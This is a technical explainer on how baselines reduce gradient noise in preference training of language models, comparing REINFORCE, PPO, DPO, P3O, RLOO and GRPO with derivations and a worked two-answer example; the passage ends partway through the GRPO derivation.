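# Variance reduction and baselines in preference optimisation versus policy-gradient fine-tuning of language models

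## Preference training, policy gradients and why gradient noise matters

Preference training is one of the later stages in making a language model. A network trained only to predict text will continue a passage but makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides this further training into fine-tuning on example instructions and answers, fine-tuning on preferences, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. Preference fine-tuning uses judgements of the form "this response is better than that one", which are often easier to collect than expert-written answers.

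Developers have two main ways of using such judgements. In policy-gradient reinforcement learning, the model generates responses, a second network rates them, and each update makes highly rated responses more likely. Because the responses are sampled at random, the updates are noisy, and practitioners usually subtract a reference level, called the baseline, from each rating to reduce the noise. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) instead fits the model directly to the ranked pairs, without generating responses during training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* and wrote that their formulation "yields a reward function that does not require any baselines". Testing that claim first requires understanding what a baseline does and what goes wrong without one.

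### From preference pairs to an objective

A preference pair consists of a prompt x, two responses to it, and a label marking the one a judge preferred. The usual way to learn from such pairs is to assume that every response carries a hidden number, its reward r(x,y), and that the gap between two rewards sets the odds of the judgement. This is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

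The logistic function σ turns a gap of 0 into a 50% preference, a gap of 1 into 73% and a gap of 3 into 95%.

A reward model estimates these rewards, and is typically a language model with one extra layer that outputs a single number. Training minimises the average of −log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)) over the pairs, where y_w is the preferred response to prompt x and y_l is the other. This loss depends only on differences between rewards. Lambert notes that adding the same constant to every reward does not change the predicted preferences. Because each comparison is between responses to the same prompt, the constant can differ between prompts. A reward model may therefore score answers to one question near 10 and answers to another near −3 for reasons unrelated to their quality.

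The next step is to train the language model against these rewards. Seen as a probability distribution over responses, the model is a policy, π(y|x). The standard goal is the KL-regularised objective, which training maximises:

E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The expectation runs over prompts from a dataset and responses from the policy. The reference policy π_ref is a frozen copy of the starting model, the KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from it, and β sets how much reward a given departure must earn. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only near the responses it learned from, and a policy without the penalty can collapse onto a few high-reward answers. The divergence is itself an average of log(π/π_ref) over the policy's responses, so the whole objective is the average of one quantity per response, the KL-regularised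 return:

r(x,y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)).

### The policy gradient and the baseline

Gradient training needs the derivative of that average with respect to the model's parameters. The parameters act on it by changing which responses come up, and one cannot differentiate through a piece of sampled text. The way round is an identity from calculus, ∇π = π ∇ log π. Leaving the penalty aside for a moment and writing the sum over all responses to one prompt:

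∇ Σ π(y|x) r(x,y) = Σ π(y|x) r(x,y) ∇ log π(y|x) = E[r(x,y) ∇ log π(y|x)].

The vector ∇ log π(y|x) is the score of the response, the direction in parameter space that makes the response more likely. The policy gradient is therefore the expectation of reward times score, and we can estimate it by sampling a response, rating it and multiplying its reward r by its score. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, named this family of estimators REINFORCE. His update rule already included a baseline b, with the parameters moving by a learning rate times (r − b) times the score.

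Subtracting b is legitimate because the score averages to zero over the policy's own samples:

E[∇ log π(y|x)] = Σ π(y|x) ∇ log π(y|x)

= Σ ∇π(y|x)

= ∇ Σ π(y|x) = ∇1 = 0.

Response probabilities sum to one for any parameter values, so the score, ∇ log π, averages to zero over responses sampled from the policy. Multiplying the score by a baseline b that does not depend on the sampled response keeps that average at zero, so replacing the reward r with the advantage r − b leaves the expected gradient unchanged. The KL penalty contains log π, which also depends on the parameters, but differentiating it only adds −β times the score, which averages to zero. The full gradient is therefore the expected value of the KL-regularised return times the score.

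*Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) states the condition on b for language models: a baseline may depend on the prompt, or on anything else that is independent of the sampled response given the prompt. The baseline can therefore be the reward of a separate response to the same prompt, but not the reward of the sampled response itself. In the extreme case where b = r(x,y), every advantage is zero and the policy never changes.

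Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the policy-gradient method used in early preference training, limits how much each update can gain from changing the policy's probabilities and usually takes its baseline from a learned value network, the critic. DPO trains the policy on stored preference pairs with the same kind of loss as a reward model, but uses the policy's log-probabilities relative to the reference policy in place of separate rewards. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which is common in recent experiments, drops PPO's critic and compares several responses to the same prompt. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) reports that open-source developers largely abandoned critics after GRPO's success in the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, but that strong recent results have revived interest in them.

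### Two answers, A and B

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, A and B. The policy and the reference policy both give each answer a probability of 0.5, so the KL penalty is zero here. The reward model assigns 11 to A and 10 to B, so under the Bradley-Terry model a judge would pick A 73% of the time. The policy has one parameter, the logit of A, with π(A) = σ(logit). Williams derived the score for this kind of unit, which is 1 − π(A) when A is sampled and −π(A) when B is sampled. In this example, those values are +0.5 and −0.5.

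Expected reward is 10 + π(A), so the true gradient with respect to the logit is π(A)(1 − π(A)) = 0.25, a mild push towards A. A gradient estimated from one sampled answer is 11 × 0.5 = +5.5 if the answer is A and 10 × (−0.5) = −5.0 if it is B. These estimates average to the true gradient, but each is off by 5.25, and half of the draws give the wrong sign. The gradient variance, which is the expected squared distance of a sampled gradient from its mean, is 5.25², or about 27.6.

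With a baseline of 10.5, A has an advantage of +0.5 and B has an advantage of −0.5. Multiplying each advantage by its score gives 0.25 in both cases, so the variance is 0. Drawing B now makes B less likely because its reward of 10 is below the baseline, whereas without the baseline it made B more likely because the reward is positive.

The difference compounds over a run. With a learning rate of 0.1 and no baseline, a first draw of B lowers the logit to −0.5 and π(A) to 0.38, so a second B is more likely than not. Williams described this as a biased random walk with some probability of ending at the inferior output. With any baseline between the two rewards, every step favours the better output. A baseline can remove the noise completely in this example, but a real policy has a vast number of possible responses and billions of parameters, and one number per prompt cannot in general cancel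 the noise across all of them.

To compare settings it helps to have a measure that weighs noise against what the gradient is trying to estimate. Pernot and Retault (2026), in *Drowning in Routine*, define the signal-to-noise ratio as the length of the mean gradient divided by the square root of the gradient variance. Here are the values for single draws in the example:

| Rewards (A, B) | Baseline | Gradient if A | Gradient if B | Mean | Variance | Signal-to-noise ratio |
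|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11, 10 | none | 5.5 | −5.0 | 0.25 | 27.6 | 0.048 |
| 11, 10 | 10.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | no noise |
| 11, 10 | 10.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 1.7 |
| 11, 10 | 30 | −9.5 | 10.0 | 0.25 | 95.1 | 0.026 |
| 111, 110 | none | 55.5 | −55.0 | 0.25 | 3,053 | 0.005 |
| 110, 100 | none | 55.0 | −50.0 | 2.5 | 2,756 | 0.048 |

Baselines of 10.5 and 30 both leave the gradient estimate unbiased, but they affect its variance differently. The variance in this example is (10.5 − b)²/4, which grows with the square of the baseline's distance from 10.5, so a baseline of 30 gives a higher variance than no baseline (b = 0).

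Adding 100 to both rewards changes neither the preference between the answers nor the optimal policy, but it raises the variance of the gradient estimate more than a hundredfold. Preference data don't determine the overall level of the rewards, so a reward model's outputs can include a shift like this. Subtracting a baseline also shifts the rewards, but in a direction that reduces the variance.

Multiplying both rewards by 10 has a different effect. The mean gradient and its standard deviation both grow tenfold, so their ratio stays at 0.048 and the relative noise is unchanged. But the reward gap is now 10, so with the same β, the policy will move further from the reference policy.

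### What noise costs

Averaging over more responses reduces the noise. The mean of B independent samples has 1/B of the variance of one sample, so halving the typical error takes four times as many responses. The number needed depends on the gradient noise scale, which is the single-sample variance divided by the squared length of the mean gradient, or one over the square of the signal-to-noise ratio. For the two answers without a baseline, the noise scale is 441. In a batch of 441 responses, the noise is as large as the signal, and the averaged gradient points towards A in only about 83% of batches.

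*An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (McCandlish et al., 2018) introduced the measure and showed how to estimate it with little extra computation. Noise inflates the squared norm of a small-batch gradient more than that of a large-batch one, so measuring the norm at two batch sizes gives two equations that can be solved for the signal and the variance. When a batch is split across several devices, the gradient norms before and after averaging across devices provide these two measurements. The individual estimates are noisy, so *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025), which used batches of 1 and 64, averaged over 4,096 of them before taking the ratio.

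Gradient noise is large in real training even with a baseline. In *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics with GRPO, using eight responses per prompt. If a gradient is mostly noise, its norm should scale with the inverse square root of the batch size, an exponent of −0.5. They measured an exponent of −0.468 between 64 and 1,024 prompts per update. Gradient norm is only an indirect proxy for variance, but the fit suggests that noise still dominated updates averaged over 8,192 responses. The pattern weakened only at larger batch sizes. Doubling the batch from 2,048 to 4,096 prompts reduced the norm to 0.82 of its previous value, whereas pure noise would have reduced it to 0.71.

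Noise also limits step size, because random errors cancel over many updates only if each update is small. When Li and colleagues raised the learning rate with the square root of the batch size, progress per response stayed about the same up to batches of 1,024 prompts. When they doubled the batch but kept the learning rate fixed, the model needed 67% more responses to reach the target. A less noisy gradient therefore helps when the trainer uses it to take larger steps. The same presumably applies when a better baseline reduces the noise, though their experiment changed the noise only through batch size.

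Common optimisers do not make this adjustment automatically. Wei and colleagues point out that the step size of AdamW, a standard choice for language models, depends little on the gradient's magnitude, so a batch that is nearly all noise can move the parameters about as far as a clean one. The gradient's direction matters instead, and for an unbiased estimator they approximate the expected cosine between the batch gradient and the true gradient as 1/√(1 + ν/B), where ν is the noise scale and B is the batch size. The cosine is about 0.71 when the batch size equals the noise scale and 0.1 when the batch size is a hundredth of the noise scale.

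Longer responses make the gradient noisier. The score of a response is a sum over its tokens, and for rewards between 0 and 1 with no baseline, Wei and colleagues derive an upper bound on the variance that grows in proportion to the number of tokens. Pernot and Retault identify one cause in tasks with many steps. Some steps have no effect on the outcome, so their contributions average to zero, but the gradient estimate from each sampled run still multiplies their scores by the advantage of the whole run. These steps add variance but no signal, much as a reward shift does. In a toy environment where only a fraction ρ of the steps mattered, crediting each step separately improved the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor that grew as 1/√ρ.

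The last problem is instability, which tends to appear late in training. Han and Yang (2026), in *Non-Uniform Noise-to-Signal Ratio in the REINFORCE Policy-Gradient Estimator*, calculated the exact ratio of variance to squared signal for a class of control problems, without baselines. The ratio typically rose as the policy approached the optimum, in some cases without limit, and stochastic gradient descent then often failed to converge. These control problems are far from language models, but the two-answer example shows the same pattern. Without the KL penalty, its noise scale rises from 441 at π(A) = 0.5 to about 1,130 at 0.9 and 10,100 at 0.99. At 0.99, a draw of A contributes +0.11, while the one draw in a hundred that yields B contributes −9.9, which cancels ninety draws of A. A KL penalty moves the optimum away from certainty but does not remove the problem, because the true gradient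 is zero at the optimum while the sampled gradients, without a baseline, generally are not.

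## Checking whether an objective needs a baseline

A training method needs a baseline if the overall level of the rewards affects its sampled gradient. A quick test is to add the same arbitrary amount c(x) to the reward of every response to a prompt x and recompute the gradient from the same samples. The shift changes neither the preferences nor the optimal policy, so any change in the sampled gradient is noise.

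The test has to use the sampled gradient. Adding c(x) to the rewards never changes the expected policy gradient, so every version of REINFORCE would pass a test on the expectation. Plain REINFORCE fails on the sampled gradient because each sample's gradient changes by c(x) times the score. This is why adding 100 to both rewards in the two-answer example changed the gradient for A from 5.5 to 55.5. A fixed baseline of 10.5 also fails, because it doesn't change with the rewards. A baseline passes if it rises by c(x) when the rewards do, as the average reward of several responses to the same prompt does.

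DPO passes this check because rewards enter its training only through the labels, and adding the same constant to all rewards doesn't change the label probabilities. But DPO also defines its own rewards through the policy's probabilities, and you have to follow the derivation to see what fixes their level.

### Deriving the DPO loss

The starting point is the KL-regularised return, whose average the policy should maximise. Writing the reward as β log exp(r/β) merges the return's two terms into one logarithm:

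r(x,y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) = −β log( π(y|x) / [π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β)] ).

The expression in square brackets is the reference policy with each response weighted up or down by its reward. These weighted probabilities do not sum to one. Their sum is the partition function Z(x), and dividing by it gives a proper distribution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

Substituting π* turns the objective into

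β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term, β log Z(x), does not depend on the policy. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so π* is the optimal policy. The best KL-regularised return attainable on the prompt, which is the soft value, is therefore β log Z(x).

Computing Z(x) for a language model would mean summing over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues avoid this by solving the formula for the reward:

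r(x,y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

Every reward is thus the sum of a log-ratio, which two language models suffice to compute, and the soft value, which is the same for all responses to the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards on one prompt, so the soft value cancels:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ( β log(π*(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)) − β log(π*(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)) ).

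The last step is to put the policy being trained in the place of π* and fit it to the labels by maximum likelihood. With r̂(x,y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) for the implicit reward, the DPO loss is

L = −E[ log σ( r̂(x,y_w) − r̂(x,y_l) ) ].

The derivative of −log σ(u) is −σ(−u), so the gradient is

∇L = −β E[ σ( r̂(x,y_l) − r̂(x,y_w) ) · ( ∇ log π(y_w|x) − ∇ log π(y_l|x) ) ].

An appendix of the DPO paper prints this formula with the two rewards inside σ in the wrong order; the main text and Lambert's textbook have it right. A descent step makes the preferred response more likely relative to the other. The weight σ(r̂(x,y_l) − r̂(x,y_w)) is the probability of the wrong ordering under the implicit rewards, so pairs that the model already orders correctly by a wide margin contribute little. The weight seems to matter in practice, because when Rafailov and colleagues raised the likelihood of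 preferred responses and lowered that of the others without it, the model answered summarisation prompts by repeating a single word.

In the two-answer example, both implicit rewards start at zero, so the weight is 0.5, and the difference between the two scores is 1. A pair in which the judge preferred A raises the logit of A by 0.5β times the learning rate, and a pair in which the judge preferred B lowers it by the same amount. With many labels, the upward and downward updates balance when the implicit rewards differ by 1, at π(A) = σ(1/β). Adding 100 to both underlying rewards changes none of these numbers.

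### The reward that DPO selects

Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt. For example, the reward pairs (11, 10), (111, 110) and (0.5, −0.5) are in the same equivalence class. They prove in two short lemmas that equivalent rewards give the same preference probabilities and the same optimal policy. The first result holds under both the Bradley-Terry model and its extension to longer rankings, the Plackett-Luce model. The second holds because adding f(x) to the reward multiplies both the numerator of π* and Z(x) by exp(f(x)/β), which cancels. Preference data can therefore identify at most the equivalence class, which is enough to train the policy.

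A separate reward model can end up anywhere in the class, but DPO always ends up at one particular member. Its implicit reward satisfies

Σ π_ref(y|x) exp(r̂(x,y)/β) = Σ π(y|x) = 1,

because a language model's probabilities sum to one. The left-hand side is the partition function of r̂, so the soft value of the implicit reward is β log 1 = 0. This holds at every step of training and not only at the end.

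The restriction loses no generality, because subtracting β log Z(x) from any reward gives an equivalent reward of the required form, as long as the reference policy gives every response some probability. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that each equivalence class contains only one reward of this form. If r̂ + f(x) were the implicit reward of some other policy, that policy would have to be π(y|x) exp(f(x)/β), and its probabilities sum to one only if f(x) = 0.

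The table gives the selected rewards in the example for three values of β. The last column is the gradient variance at the start of training for REINFORCE with the soft value as its baseline.

| β | Optimal π(A) | Soft value | DPO reward of A | DPO reward of B | Variance at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 10.93 | 0.07 | −0.93 | 0.046 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 10.62 | 0.38 | −0.62 | 0.0036 |
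| 10 | 0.525 | 10.51 | 0.49 | −0.51 | 0.00004 |

The two DPO rewards always differ by 1, as the original rewards do. Only their level varies with β.

### The argument about baselines

Section 5.2 of the DPO paper uses this result to diagnose instability in PPO and other methods that train a policy alongside a critic. Suppose we train a policy by minimising its divergence from the optimum, KL(π ‖ π*). Expanding π* gives the paper's equation 10, in which training maximises

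E[ r(x,y) − β log Σ π_ref(y′|x) exp(r(x,y′)/β) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) ],

where the outer average runs over the policy's own responses and the inner sum over all responses y′. The middle term is the soft value, and the rest is the usual KL-regularised return. Reward minus soft value is exactly the reward that DPO selects, so equation 10 is the standard objective applied to the DPO reward.

The soft value is constant for a given prompt, so leaving it out does not affect the optimal policy. But Rafailov and colleagues argue that without it the policy gradient "could have high variance", making learning unstable. They are therefore treating the soft value as a baseline. The exact sum is impractical to compute, so they mention two substitutes that trainers use. Trainers can learn a value function, which Rafailov and colleagues say can be difficult to optimise, or subtract the reward of a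 human-written completion, which they describe as essentially a single-sample Monte Carlo estimate of the normalising term. They conclude that the DPO reward does not require any baselines.

When the human-written completion is the only sample, β log exp(r/β) equals r, so the estimate of the soft value is that completion's reward. This estimate is biased downwards, because the logarithm of an average exceeds the average of the logarithms. If the completion is A or B with equal probability, the estimate averages 10.5, while the soft value at β = 0.1 is 10.93. The reward is still a valid baseline, because the completion is independent of the response that the policy samples. The gradient therefore remains unbiased. The baseline also passes the shift test, because it shifts with all the other rewards. In the example, using it cuts the gradient variance from 27.6 to 0.0625.

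### The soft value as a baseline

The soft value is not the best baseline at the start of training. In the example, the mean reward of 10.5 removes all of the noise, while the soft value leaves a little. The difference between the two baselines depends on β. According to *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026), a soft value estimated from a group of responses approaches the group's highest reward as β goes to zero and its mean reward as β grows. This is why the soft values in the table fall from near 11 towards 10.5 as β increases. In general, the soft value exceeds the reference policy's mean reward by β · KL(π_ref ‖ π*), so it is a poorer starting baseline when the optimum lies far from the reference policy.

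The ranking reverses at the optimum. If we set π = π* in the formula for the reward, every response has the same KL-regularised return, which is the soft value. Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026) build their analysis in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* on the property that every advantage at the optimum is zero when the soft value is the baseline. At β = 1, the optimal policy gives A a probability of 0.731, and the returns of A and B are both 10.62. Without a baseline, a draw of A contributes +2.9 to the gradient estimate and a draw of B contributes −7.8, although the true gradient is zero. With a baseline of 10.62, both contributions are zero.

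The current policy's average KL-regularised return is a good baseline both at the start of training and at the optimum. It equals the mean reward at the start, when the KL penalty is zero, and the soft value at the optimum. The average reward alone is too high at the optimum (10.73 for β = 1) because it omits the penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

Gong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, use the dependence on β to estimate the policy's mean reward during training without a KL penalty. Before training, they use responses from the reference policy to estimate the expected reward of the optimal policy for a given β. This quantity is similar to the soft value but omits the penalty. A very large β corresponds to the untrained policy and a β near zero to a fully trained one. At each step they choose the β that best fits the rewards in the current batch, and in their runs the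 chosen value generally fell as training went on. After they also pooled rewards across prompts, their estimate had a mean squared error 69% lower than that of a single average over the whole batch.

*Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (Brantley, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses an estimate of the soft value directly. Its method, A*-PO, first draws eight responses per prompt from the reference policy and computes β log of the average of exp(r/β). The logarithm still biases the estimate, but the bias shrinks quickly with more samples. In the two-answer example at β = 0.1, the average estimate rises from 10.5 with one sample to 10.92 with eight, close to the true 10.93. A*-PO then samples one fresh response per prompt and minimises the squared difference between β log(π/π_ref) and the reward minus the estimated soft value. On fresh samples, the gradient of this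 loss is, up to a factor of 2β, the policy gradient with the estimated soft value as its baseline.

A*-PO worked well on competition-style mathematics problems. Training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model took 11.0 hours, against 20.5 for PPO and 20.2 for GRPO, and the model scored 76.2% on the MATH500 benchmark, against 74.4% and 73.2%. These results are only indirect evidence for the soft value as a baseline, for two reasons. First, A*-PO also generates fewer responses during training than GRPO and has no critic to train. Second, Brantley and colleagues estimated the soft value with β = 0.5 but trained the policy with β = 0.001. If the reference policy solves a problem half the time, and a correct answer earns a reward of 1, the soft value is 0.72 with β = 0.5 and 0.999 with β = 0.001. They therefore subtracted a compromise between the mean and the maximum reward.

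### How far the claim holds

The claim that DPO needs no baseline is exactly true for reward shifts. Adding any c(x) to the reward leaves the DPO gradient unchanged, whereas a critic or a sampled baseline has to estimate the reward level and can be inaccurate.

The soft value cancels because responses are paired, not because the method avoids reinforcement learning. A method that instead fits β log(π/π_ref) to the reward of one stored response at a time keeps the soft value in its loss and must supply it. DRO, a method of this type, learns the soft value with a second model during training. *Value-Free Policy Optimization via Reward Partitioning* (2025) reports that approximating this value can be unstable and that the two models' parameters are tightly coupled. The paper instead estimates the partition function from the data.

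Errors in the soft value matter more here than in a policy gradient. If β = 1 and the estimate is 10 instead of 10.62, the targets for the implicit rewards are 1 and 0, which would require probabilities of 1.36 for A and 0.5 for B. No policy can meet both targets. If the stored data contain A and B equally often, the squared error is smallest at π(A) = 0.66, below the correct 0.73. With fresh samples from the policy, the same error would add noise to the gradient but no bias.

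Section 5.2 argues that policy gradients without the soft value could have high variance, but the paper doesn't measure this. Its experiments compare rewards, KL divergences and win rates, and its appendices contain no data on gradient variance for either method. The size of the effect also depends on which reward model is chosen from the equivalence class. Leaving out the baseline gives a variance of 27.6 with rewards of 11 and 10, but zero with the equivalent rewards 0.5 and −0.5. Rafailov and colleagues note that earlier work normalised rewards to a mean of zero on each prompt for this reason, and they used a version of PPO that normalises rewards in their own runs.

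DPO gradients can still have high variance. The noise from the reward level is gone, but the labels are still random. At β = 0.1, the first pair in the example moves the logit in proportion to +0.05 or −0.05, depending on the label, and 27% of the labels move it in the wrong direction. The choice of prompts and responses in each batch adds more noise.

Even the reward that DPO selects would benefit from a baseline in a policy gradient. At β = 0.1, its values are 0.07 and −0.93. Running REINFORCE on them from the starting policy gives a variance of 0.046, which a baseline of −0.43 would remove. "Does not require" is still fair, since 0.046 is tiny next to 27.6. But the reward's soft value of zero makes zero the ideal baseline only when the policy reaches the optimum.

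The shift test also doesn't check how an objective handles the scale of the rewards. GRPO passes the test because it subtracts the group's average reward. But it then divides by the group's standard deviation, so its treatment of a pair of responses depends on the other responses in the group. *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (2025) gives an example with two responses whose rewards are 1.0 and 0.6. In a group of their own, their advantages differ by 2.0. Adding two worse responses to the group reduces the difference to about 0.9. In DPO, the margin for a pair depends only on the two responses and the prompt.

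### Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization

A policy gradient can have the same invariance as DPO if rewards enter it only as differences. *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) introduces such a method, P3O, to address a mismatch in the usual pipeline, where the reward model is trained on comparisons but PPO optimises that model's absolute scores.

They argue against PPO with a version of the shift test. They call an algorithm invariant if two equivalent reward functions lead to identical policy updates on the same prompts and responses. PPO computes its advantages from the reward, which arrives at the last token, and from the critic's predictions at each token. If we add c(x) to the reward and leave the critic unchanged, each token's advantage changes by c(x) times a discount factor that is smaller for tokens further from the end. With a typical discount of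 0.95 per token, a shift of 100 adds 100 to the advantage of the last token and about 8 to that of a token fifty places earlier. The size of the updates and their distribution over the response therefore both depend on c(x), which is arbitrary.

The theorem assumes that the critic starts from the same initial values in both cases. Once the critic has fully learned the shift, its predictions are higher by c(x) and the advantages return to what they were. So PPO fails the test while its critic is still learning the shift. How much this matters depends on how much the reward level varies between prompts and how fast the critic learns, which the theorem doesn't cover. It does show that part of what the critic learns is arbitrary offsets.

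To derive P3O, Wu and colleagues start from the ordinary policy gradient and use the policy's mean reward as the baseline. They write that mean as an average over a second response y₂ and then average the result with its mirror image, in which the two responses swap roles. For two independent responses from the current policy, this gives

E[ (r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)) · ( ∇ log π(y₁|x) − ∇ log π(y₂|x) ) / 2 ].

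The reward of each of the two responses serves as the baseline for the other, which is the smallest case of a leave-one-out baseline. The rewards include the KL penalty. The estimate is unbiased and needs no critic, and any shift c(x) added to both rewards cancels inside the first bracket.

The P3O and DPO gradients have the same direction, since both raise the probability of one response relative to the other. P3O weights this direction by half the measured reward difference, while DPO weights it by β times the probability that its implicit rewards misorder the pair. Wu and colleagues suspect that this difference explains why DPO tends to reach high rewards with a larger KL divergence. A policy-gradient step aims to improve the objective itself, while DPO moves towards the final policy in a different way, and its intermediate policies need not balance reward and divergence well. Wu and colleagues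 do not test this hypothesis separately.

In the two-answer example, half of all pairs contain two identical answers and give a gradient of zero. The other half contain one A and one B and give a gradient of 0.5. The mean is the correct 0.25, and the variance is 0.0625 per pair, compared with 13.8 for two draws without a baseline. Adding 100 to both rewards leaves these gradients unchanged, so P3O passes the shift test. It still has some noise because it estimates the reward level from only one other response.

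To reuse responses from a slightly older policy, P3O multiplies each pair's contribution by the ratio of new to old probability for both responses. Like PPO, it also limits the size of updates. One version clips the probability ratio of each response separately. The other clips the pair jointly, so that a pair stops contributing once log(π(y₁|x)/π(y₂|x)) has moved by more than a set amount in the direction the rewards favour. Joint clipping gave the better trade-off between reward and KL divergence on summarisation. Compared with no clipping, it helped most early in training and at high learning rates, but it slightly lowered the final reward.

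Wu and colleagues tested P3O on summaries of Reddit posts with a 6-billion-parameter model, and on Anthropic's dialogue dataset with models of 1 and 6 billion parameters. They compared it with PPO and with an online form of DPO, in which the policy generates new pairs of responses and the reward model labels them by sampling from Bradley-Terry probabilities. They tuned the learning rate for PPO and reused it for the other two methods, and doubled PPO's batch so that all three used the same number of responses. On summaries, DPO's KL divergence was 25% higher than P3O's at the same reward. On dialogue, P3O achieved a higher reward than PPO or DPO at a given KL divergence, for both model sizes.

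For a direct comparison on dialogue, they took the checkpoint of each method with the highest reward and asked GPT-4 which responses were more helpful:

| | P3O | Online DPO | PPO | Starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | −0.302 | −0.298 | −0.613 | −1.195 |
| KL divergence per response | 9.83 | 12.01 | 7.02 | 0 |
| Average length in tokens | 80 | 89 | 109 | 113 |

In comparisons judged by GPT-4, P3O won 57.0% against PPO and 69.3% against the starting model. Online DPO won 45.4% against P3O, although their reward-model scores were about equal.

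These results show that a policy gradient without a critic can compete with PPO, but they do not isolate the effect of invariance. P3O also differs from PPO in how it clips and in treating the whole response as a single action. The PPO checkpoint had moved less far from the starting model, and its responses were a third longer. Online DPO also passes the shift test but made a different trade-off from P3O, so the weighting of pairs must matter too. A more direct experiment would add a different random offset to the reward model's scores for each prompt, then train PPO and P3O on both the original and the shifted scores. P3O's runs would be identical in exact arithmetic, and any drop in PPO's performance would measure how much the arbitrary reward level harms it.

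## Choosing a baseline for policy-gradient training

P3O takes its baseline from one other response to the same prompt. Trainers have cheaper options and more expensive ones, and the two-answer example gives a simple way to compare them. If the policy gives A a probability of p, the variance of one sampled gradient with baseline b is

p(1 − p)(b* − b)², where b* = 11 − p.

Here b* is the best baseline, which is 10.5 at p = 0.5, as before. The formula omits the KL penalty. A trainer who includes the penalty in the reward replaces r with the KL-regularised return in everything that follows.

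### A running average or one greedy response

The cheapest baseline is the average of all rewards so far,

b = (1/S) Σ r(x_s, y_s),

where s runs over the S training steps to date. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, included it in a comparison described below. It requires storing one number, but that number is the same for every prompt, and a reward model can score different prompts at very different levels. Suppose half of the training prompts have answers worth 11 and 10, and the other half have answers worth −3 and −4. The running average settles at 3.5. At p = 0.5, it lowers the variance on the high-scoring prompts from 27.6 to 12.3, but raises it on the low-scoring prompts from 3.1 to 12.3. It also lags behind an improving policy, because old rewards hold the average down.

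A baseline that follows the prompt costs one extra response. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Optimal Token Baseline*, describe ReMax, a 2023 method that uses the reward of the greedy response:

b(x) = r(x, ŷ), where ŷ takes the policy's most probable token at every step.

The trainer has to generate and score the greedy response ŷ but doesn't train on it. The gradient stays unbiased because ŷ depends on the prompt and the current policy, not on the sampled response. The baseline also passes the shift test.

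ReMax works poorly when the greedy response is much better or worse than a typical sample. With rewards of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, its baseline can only be 0 or 1. If the greedy answer is correct, every correct sample has an advantage of zero, so only wrong samples contribute to the gradient for that prompt.

### Several responses to the same prompt

Leave-one-out, or RLOO, samples G responses to each prompt and gives each one the average reward of the others as its baseline. Writing sᵢ for the score ∇ log π(yᵢ|x), the gradient estimate is

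(1/G) Σᵢ (rᵢ − bᵢ) sᵢ, where bᵢ = (1/(G − 1)) Σ_{j≠i} rⱼ.

Like P3O's, this estimate is unbiased and needs no critic, and every response also serves as training data.

With two responses, the estimate becomes

½[(r₁ − r₂)s₁ + (r₂ − r₁)s₂] = ½(r₁ − r₂)(s₁ − s₂).

This is the P3O gradient before clipping. In the two-answer example, it has a mean of 0.25 and a variance of 0.0625 per pair. DPO's gradient has the same direction, s₁ − s₂, but a different weight.

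The KL penalty brings the two weights closer together. Let Δr be the difference between the two rewards and Δr̂ the difference between the two implicit rewards. The penalty subtracts the implicit reward from each reward, so the leave-one-out weight on s₁ − s₂ becomes

½(Δr − Δr̂).

DPO's weight depends on a random label. Averaging over labels drawn from the Bradley-Terry model gives

β(σ(Δr) − σ(Δr̂)).

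Both expressions are zero when the implicit rewards differ by the same amount as the true rewards, so both methods have the same target policy. Otherwise, the leave-one-out weight grows in proportion to the mismatch, while DPO's weight can't exceed β. At the start of the example, the leave-one-out weight is 0.5 and DPO's average weight is 0.23β. Leave-one-out takes the exact reward difference from the reward model, whereas DPO recovers it only on average over many labels.

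For larger groups, the leave-one-out gradient is the average of ½(rᵢ − rⱼ)(sᵢ − sⱼ) over all pairs in the group, a type of average called a U-statistic. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses this structure to show that group-based training is asymptotically equivalent to an "oracle" method that has access to the policy's true mean reward on every prompt.

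GRPO uses the mean of the whole group, r̄, which includes the response's own reward. This breaks the independence condition, but the consequence is simple. Since r̄ = rᵢ/G + bᵢ(G − 1)/G,

rᵢ − r̄ = ((G − 1)/G)(rᵢ − bᵢ).

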